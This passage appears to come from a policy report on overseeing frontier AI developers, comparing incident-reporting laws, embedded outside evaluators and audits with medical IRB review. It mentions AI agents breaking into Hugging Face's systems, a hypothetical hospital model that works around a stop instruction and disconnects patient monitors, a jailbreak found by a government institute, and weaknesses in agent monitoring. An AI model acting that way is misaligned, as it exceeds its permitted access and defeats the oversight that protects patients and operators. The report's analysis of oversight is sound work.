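For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. A company that feared bad publicity could easily decide that the California fine was worth paying.

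SB 53's definition of an incident is a bigger weakness than the fine. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high threshold for what developers must report. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July without causing any known injury, so the attack may well have fallen below that threshold. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition.

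In November, the governor's expert panel recommended wider reporting, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a power for officials to shut down a dangerous system if its developer refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet. A developer will know little after 48 hours, but the EU code addresses this by requiring a short first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

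California can also use older laws. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the complaint describes as one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the case rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state wants $2,500 per violation and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), an order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has had this problem and that the suit singles it out. A court order could be as strict as any IRB requirement, but it would come long after the accident.

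### Changes that don't cause an accident

AI law has no real equivalent of the amendment. In California, a large developer must publish a new report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests before deploying a "substantially modified" version. It must also update its safety framework at least once a year, and normally sends the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but none of these documents needs anyone's approval.

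The EU code is closer to the older systems. A developer that signs it must update its risk assessment if a change, such as access to new tools, seriously undermines the earlier argument that the model was safe enough. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish updating the assessment before customers get the new version.

Companies' own policies fill some of the gap, but companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that one round had been three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued, perhaps correctly, that a tight schedule produced rushed, poorer tests.

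### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, where they can check what a developer does between releases. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Anthropic also has outsiders review parts of its Risk Reports.

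| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Who selects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Without Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can require narrow cuts, and METR can dispute them publicly | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Models, code, data, monitoring systems and staff, as each assessment requires | Assessors publish their own reports, with limits on what they learn from staff | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential material | OpenAI |
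| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report and some unpublished evidence | METR publishes its own review | METR can comment on cuts to the report | Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval since April 2026 |
| SecureBio's review of the August Risk Report | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval | The same |

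Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's plan for three levels of access. METR is at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest, with a narrow task and no right to publish freely, though Anthropic may give it more access after the current review. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that will see trade secrets, but it means a new evaluator has to please the company to gain the freedom to criticise it.

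OpenAI gave each of its assessors a different task. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

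Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can cut confidential evidence behind it. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing.

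Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics say these terms fall short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. An employee is unlikely to complain about management under that condition. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

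The companies do have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who moves between rival laboratories could carry valuable methods from one to the other. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its public systems earlier in the year, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have company staff watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. It also reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although their leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval of full reports.

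METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, then published a second review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the text. The section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including a survey of how its staff use AI. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. METR (2026) went further with an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the full text and judging Anthropic's cuts against four criteria. Readers who can't see the missing passages need an outside reviewer to assess the cuts in this way.

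METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR examined each company as a whole. It plans to repeat the review periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. This is the closest thing in AI to continuing review, though companies take part voluntarily and decide which private information METR may disclose.

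In October, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Evaluators who find a weakness often can't check whether it has been fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed, and that nothing obliged the company to listen to its testers. Future agreements should give evaluators the right to retest.

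### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. This covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems they were not supposed to.
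2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other layers and make sure that management acts on them.

Banks use much the same arrangement. Each layer is there in case the one before it fails, so the engineer who configures a monitor should not also certify it.

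The accord set no dates, but on 3 December White House officials met the companies, including SpaceX on behalf of Musk's AI business, and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA (2026), each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

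Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but not to complete a serious audit. OpenAI already counts its November agreements towards the accord, so some companies may meet the first deadline without doing anything new.

### Whether voluntary audits are enough

National Law Review makes a good case for audits of this kind. Regulators often know less about frontier models than the companies do, and a law that prescribes particular safeguards may be out of date within a year. A company can instead show an auditor that its controls work, whatever they are. A voluntary scheme can also start immediately, and the accord suggests that governments may later turn it into law. METR's work has already revealed facts to the public about Anthropic and OpenAI that no regulator had uncovered.

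The objection is that the accord has no way to hold companies to their promise. It doesn't define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor should test, require anyone to publish the results, or set out what the board committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem. No agency supervises the accord, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that his administration still expects companies to police themselves. Some members of the administration also distrust the evaluators. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

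The companies' power to choose their auditors matters even when everyone is honest. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it can probably resist this pressure better than a firm that depends on audit fees, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

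California has started to supply the missing standards. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore overstates them. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years. The governor's panel would go further and consider having the state assign auditors to companies.

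Voluntary accreditation works fairly well in medicine because it supplements compulsory rules. A hospital that fails to get accredited still has an IRB, and the FDA can still inspect its trials. The accord has no compulsory rules behind it except where state or European law provides them. Its audits are worth having while legislators decide what to require, but a clean audit should not persuade anyone that a law is unnecessary.

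### An example: a new tool and a death

Suppose a large developer in California sells a model that helps hospitals run their computer networks. The developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU code. In March 2027 it wants to let the model change network settings without a technician's approval.

The old approval covered a model that could only give advice, so the developer needs to repeat much of the review:

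- **Abilities.** Testers rerun the hacking and autonomy tests with the tool connected.
- **Safeguards.** Attackers try to misuse the tool, and engineers check that the monitoring records every command and that staff can switch the tool off by itself.
- **Users.** The developer decides which hospitals get the tool first and what the model may never touch, such as bedside monitors.
- **Documents.** The developer updates its EU risk assessment before launch. It also decides whether the model is now "substantially modified" under California law, and records why.

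The developer does all this and launches the tool. On Sunday 2 May, the model works around an instruction to stop and disconnects the bedside monitors in a Dublin hospital. A patient dies. The hospital tells the developer at 9:00 the next morning, California time.

| Latest time | Who hears | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The engineer on duty and the head of safety | They switch off the tool for every customer and preserve the logs |
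| 9:00, 4 May | A suitable public safety authority | California's 24-hour rule, if patients elsewhere are still in imminent danger |
| 5 May | The EU's AI Office | The code's two-day limit, if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
| 9:00, 6 May | New York's Department of Financial Services | The 72-hour limit |
| 13 May | The AI Office, if it has not heard already | The ten-day limit for a death |
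| 18 May | California's Office of Emergency Services | The 15-day limit |
| Every four weeks after the first EU report | The AI Office | Updates until the incident is resolved |
| 60 days after it is resolved | The AI Office | Final report |

Illinois should be listed separately, with the deadline set by its Act. In practice, the developer should send everyone the same short report within two days, stating what it knows, what it doesn't and when it will send an update. It should also tell its outside auditor and board committee about the incident, though the accord sets no deadline for either.

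The death shows that the earlier assessment was wrong, so fixing one bug is not enough to justify restoring the tool. The developer should work out why its tests missed the behaviour, repeat them, and have an outside evaluator try to reproduce the failure in the repaired version. In a hospital study under the Common Rule, the IRB could suspend the work and would decide when it resumed. The European Commission can restrict a model, but California and New York would let the developer restore the tool whenever it chose.

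If a nurse notices the blank screens in time and nobody is hurt, the tool is as dangerous as before. An IRB would still expect a report within two weeks, but in California the developer might not have to tell anyone.

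## Measuring whether review works

US law has required IRBs for some research since 1974, but hardly anyone has measured how well they protect people. Researchers know much more about how quickly boards decide and how often they disagree. The evidence on biosafety and dual-use review is even thinner than the evidence on IRBs.

### What would count as success

A review system could succeed by preventing harm, improving project design, treating similar projects alike, deciding without needless delay, and giving the public good reason to trust researchers. No single measure is enough. A board that blocked all research by rejecting every application would still be fast and perfectly consistent, and would prevent all harm from research.

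The harm that review prevents matters most and is the hardest to observe. If a study goes well after a board has changed it, nobody knows whether it would have gone badly otherwise. Some researchers drop a dangerous idea because they expect a board to object, and this leaves no record. Comparing harm in the studies each board approved doesn't help much either, since a board that oversees cancer trials will see more deaths than one that oversees questionnaires. *Institutional Review Boards* (GAO, 2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a proposal for a national database of harm to research subjects. Officials left the proposal out of the revised Common Rule after many people doubted that data from such different studies could support general conclusions.

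In principle, a randomised trial could test whether review prevents harm. Suppose that serious, avoidable harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 studies without review, and that review halves the rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to let half of the studies go ahead without review, which would often be illegal.

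Even when people have been harmed, it can be hard to agree whether review failed. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 US sites gave premature babies either a lower or a higher level of oxygen, both within the medical guidelines of the time. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. The federal regulator OHRP decided in 2013 that the lead university's IRB had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. It then put its action on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, which it had not finished by January 2023. The trial also persuaded paediatricians to recommend higher oxygen levels, which has presumably saved other babies.

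### What studies of IRBs have measured

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014, none of which was a controlled trial. About three-quarters examined administrative processes, while only seven involved research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined those terms precisely enough to measure them. In 2023, GAO still found no validated measure of participant protection.

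Lidz and colleagues documented what 20 review board panels at 10 large US medical institutions discussed in 104 reviews. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have thought some of these points too obvious to discuss. Still, boards appear to spend much of their effort on the consent form, which is the easiest document to edit.

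A board that keeps adding warnings to a consent form may leave participants less informed, because people tend to understand long information sheets less well than short ones. Boards can also miss flaws in the science. *Flying Blind*, a 2024 paper on how IRBs assess research, reports that members interviewed in earlier studies did not evaluate scientific value systematically, and that some felt unqualified to try. This matters for safety because a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

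Stanford's survey on its Ethics and Society Review came closer to measuring better designs, though it relied on the researchers' own word.

### One study before many boards

Researchers can test whether boards are consistent by sending the same application to several of them. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) did this with 12 British committees in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. The application was for a trial comparing two common ways of feeding premature babies during a blood transfusion. Doctors would include a baby unless the parents opted out.

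The committees had agreed to be tested, but their members did not know which application was the test. Nine approved the trial and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two of these committees picked at random had a 41% chance of reaching different decisions (27 of 66 possible pairs). Only 27 of the 88 committees invited were willing to take part, and the volunteers may have been unusually confident in their procedures.

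The three rejections all concerned the same question of principle, which national guidance could settle. The committees' comments varied much more. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes of this exercise and two others, one in which 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and one in which 20 considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for newborns to sleep beside their parents.

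Trace and Kolstoe found that, on average, only 23% of the issues a committee raised about the herbal medicine trial were raised by at least half of the committees. The average was 35% for the sleeping boxes and 32% for the feeding trial. Across the 15 reviews of the herbal medicine trial, committees raised 130 different issues, and only eight came up in at least half of the reviews.

Committees may agree only because they all work through the same checklist, and a low agreement score may mean that one of them noticed a danger the rest missed. But researchers have to respond to every comment a committee makes, whether or not it matters. Gale and colleagues sent one committee more than 5,000 words of replies.

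### Allowing for chance

Two boards that approve most projects will often agree by luck. Suppose that they each judge the same 100 projects:

| | Board B approves | Board B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Board A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two boards agree on 80 projects. But each board approves 80% of projects, so if their decisions were unrelated, both would approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8), both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and they would agree on 68% by chance.

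Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far the boards get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. As *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* sets out, the formula is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80%.

Kappa also depends on how many projects the boards approve. If both boards approved 40 projects, both rejected 40 and they disagreed on the other 20, with each board approving 10, they would still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If both approved everything, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. Review systems that rarely reject anything should therefore publish the whole table, along with the conditions that each board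 imposed. Boards with a high kappa could still agree on the wrong answer.

### Delay and its costs

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed a study of brain injuries through ethics review at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. No committee rejected it. Full approval took a median of 114 days, with a range from one day at hospitals in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a British one. The committees asked sensible questions about consent, brain scans and blood samples, but their reviews probably varied far less in usefulness than in length.

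A few committees can cause most of the long delays. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* examined 807 applications to 15 university committees. Three of the committees handled 30% of the studies but accounted for 82% of the unusually long committee reviews. Researchers cause delays too. In a study at 14 US sites, *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* found that the sites took 45 days to submit the project and boards then took an average of 14 days to approve it.

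Delaying research can lead to deaths. The British feeding trial was meant to prevent a gut disease that affects about 500 very premature babies a year in the UK and kills about a third of them. If the trial found a way to avoid a tenth of those deaths, about four more babies would die if the results came three months late. Nobody could identify those babies or the people whom review has saved.

### How closely officials check the boards

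About 2,300 IRBs operate in the United States. GAO found that OHRP had completed only 88 inspections in the 12 years to 2021 and had three or four staff responsible for compliance. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year.

The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. OHRP's figure comes from just 29 inspections, and the agencies classify problems differently. But OHRP also inspects more thoroughly. It sends eight to ten inspectors, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board at work, whereas the FDA examines up to three studies. A low rate of violations may therefore depend more on how thorough the inspection was than on how well the board followed the rules. The same applies to a clean audit of an AI company.

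Inspectors check whether review boards follow the rules, which is easier than checking whether they protect research participants. In its formal warnings to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. GAO asked the US health department to find ways to measure boards' effectiveness. Officials consulted advisers and held public meetings, including one in October 2024 at which experts discussed four possible approaches. The department adopted none of the four, but GAO marked its recommendation as implemented because it judged that the consultations met the recommendation's intent.

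### Schrag's case against reviewing social science

Some critics think many projects shouldn't go to a board at all. The historian Schrag (2011) argues in *The Case against Ethics Review in the Social Sciences* that committees impose silly restrictions, address a problem that hardly exists, lack expertise, apply the wrong principles and harm innocent people, and that better options are available.

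Tapscott (2025), in *“Beneficence” and Its Discontents*, argues that review of social science cannot be reformed to produce more ethical results, because these disciplines, unlike medicine, don't share a single account of benefit and harm. A doctor should avoid harming a patient in a trial, but a political scientist who interviews a corrupt official may be right to publish something that ruins the official's career.

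Schrag's alternative relies more on the professions. In IRB Advisor's *The big chill*, he points out that scholars' associations have their own codes of ethics, that professors teach these codes, and that universities have censured people who broke them. Defenders of review accept many of the complaints but would rather improve the committees than abolish them. They can also rebut the claim that social science is harmless by citing the Zurich team's Reddit experiment, whose lead researcher received a formal warning only after the team had deceived people.

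Schrag is most persuasive about ordinary interviews with adults who know they are talking to a researcher. US regulators conceded part of the point by exempting more studies and excluding oral history in the revised Common Rule. The argument is weaker for covert experiments, whose participants can't protect themselves.

Carl Schneider, a professor of law and internal medicine at the University of Michigan, would abolish the institutional review board (IRB) system. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* summarises his charge that regulators can offer "no direct evidence that IRBs prevented harm". This is a fair criticism of a compulsory system, but a benefit that nobody has measured may still be large. Researchers carried out some of the worst abuses, such as the Tuskegee study, before independent review was common. Laws, professional norms and press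 scrutiny have also changed since then, so the improvement isn't due to IRBs alone.

### The record in biology

In 2017 the US health department set up a review for proposals that researchers could "reasonably anticipate" would create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Funding agencies had to refer such proposals to the department, which gave them non-binding advice. By January 2023 it had reviewed three, all from the NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

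Perhaps very few scientists proposed such work, or agencies failed to refer it. GAO could not rule out the second explanation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, GAO concluded that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". A panel that reviews three cases in five years also gains little experience.

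To find out how many dangerous projects a review system misses, someone has to check a random sample of the projects nobody referred for review, which the government's 2026 dual-use policy allows. If auditors checked 400 randomly chosen "no" declarations and found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. Up to about 75 of every 10,000 declarations could still be wrong.

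The older policy on dual-use research of concern has received less attention in evaluations. GAO covered it in the same evaluation, but Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* lists two recommendations about the 2017 framework, one about the programme for listed pathogens, and none specifically about the dual-use policy. Secrecy makes further evaluation difficult. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits, or how many projects involved potentially dangerous pathogens.

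Researchers know even less about how well IBCs perform. No one seems to have run a biosafety version of the British exercises with identical applications. Accident reports are a poor substitute, because a laboratory that reports every spill will look worse than one that hides its spills. Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of IBC meetings, which should at least let researchers compare what the committees discuss.

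### What an AI company would have to publish

An AI company could apply the same tests to its own reviewers, but outsiders would need more than the final safety report.

| Aim | Useful evidence | Measure that rewards paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm | Incidents and near misses, with the amount of use and the share of it that the company monitors | Number of risk assessments completed |
| Better designs | The conditions that reviewers set, and whether the team met each one before release | Number of comments, or length of the report |
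| Consistency | Every decision from cases that two groups reviewed separately | Share of reviewers with a training certificate |
| Acceptable delay | All review times, with the time the team took to reply shown separately | Average review time |
| Deserved trust | How often executives overruled reviewers, and an outside survey of the reviewers | Number of public commitments |

A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the company needs to publish its monitoring coverage. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (Rosenfeld, 2020) recommends looking at the full distribution of review times, since an average doesn't show whether the delays fall on complex studies or simple ones. Rewarding reviewers for a low average could also encourage them to approve difficult cases without enough scrutiny.

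The number of overruled objections also needs careful interpretation. If executives never overrule their reviewers, the executives may respect them, or the reviewers may have learned not to object. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation would help to show which explanation is right.

The most informative test would be to give reviewers cases with known faults. GAO lists mock applications among possible ways to assess IRBs. An outside evaluator could take an old safety assessment, remove a crucial test or insert a false conclusion, and see whether the company's reviewers notice. The evaluator would need many cases to get a precise result. If reviewers caught 8 faults out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be 44% to 97%, compared with 66% to 90% if they caught 40 out of 50. The evaluator should also include sound assessments, because otherwise reviewers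 could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

Frontier companies release only a few major models a year, so most of this evidence would have to come from smaller decisions, such as giving a model a new tool. This limits what the evidence can show, because reviewers may behave differently when a flagship product is at stake.

### Whether competition defeats self-review

Competition could undermine company review even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a company $1 billion in sales and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by 2 percentage points. That reduction in risk is worth $2 billion to society. But if the company expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage, the reduction is worth $500 million to the company, so it loses money by waiting. A rival about to release a similar model makes waiting more expensive. If every company had to wait,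 each would lose fewer customers to the others, and the same delay might be worth it.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues from experience that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

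Medicine offers some evidence on what happens when reviewers compete for business. Independent IRBs, which charge for their reviews and don't belong to a research institution, handled 25% of US research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that these boards have a financial reason to approve more studies. The FDA found serious problems in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all its inspections, though it doesn't choose boards at random. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a fictitious medical device. The board later closed. The test exposed a failure that competition for clients may have caused. AI companies' auditors also depend on their clients, but they face no such tests.

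Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, argues in an open letter that people who put safety first should stop working for the frontier companies, because safety work inside them isn't slowing a dangerous race enough (*‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Transformer, 8 October 2026). He rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals, or China, would be worse, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

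In a part of the letter about self-deception, Bengio writes that for years he played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Company reviewers may have the same motive and a financial one. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing turned many of its employees into millionaires. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and the letter invites readers to join similar efforts.

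Bengio concedes that insiders have much more information and greater resources than the public, and this is a good reason to stay. If the most cautious reviewers leave, less cautious colleagues will make the decisions, and outside evaluators will have fewer allies who can tell them where to look. Whether a resignation helps therefore depends on who takes over the job and what the person who resigned does next. Benton, for example, left Anthropic to join the evaluators at METR.

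The companies can also point to their own restraint. OpenAI paused some of its training and dropped a major launch in 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Amodei has also called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Altman endorsed his plan. So competition doesn't always defeat self-review. But a few cancelled or delayed projects don't show how many others should have been stopped, and a call for everyone to slow down is partly an admission that it is hard for one company to slow down alone.

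Companies could provide better evidence by publishing their reviewers' objections and what happened to each one. If objections succeeded as often in the weeks after a rival's launch as at other times, the argument that competition weakens review would look considerably weaker.
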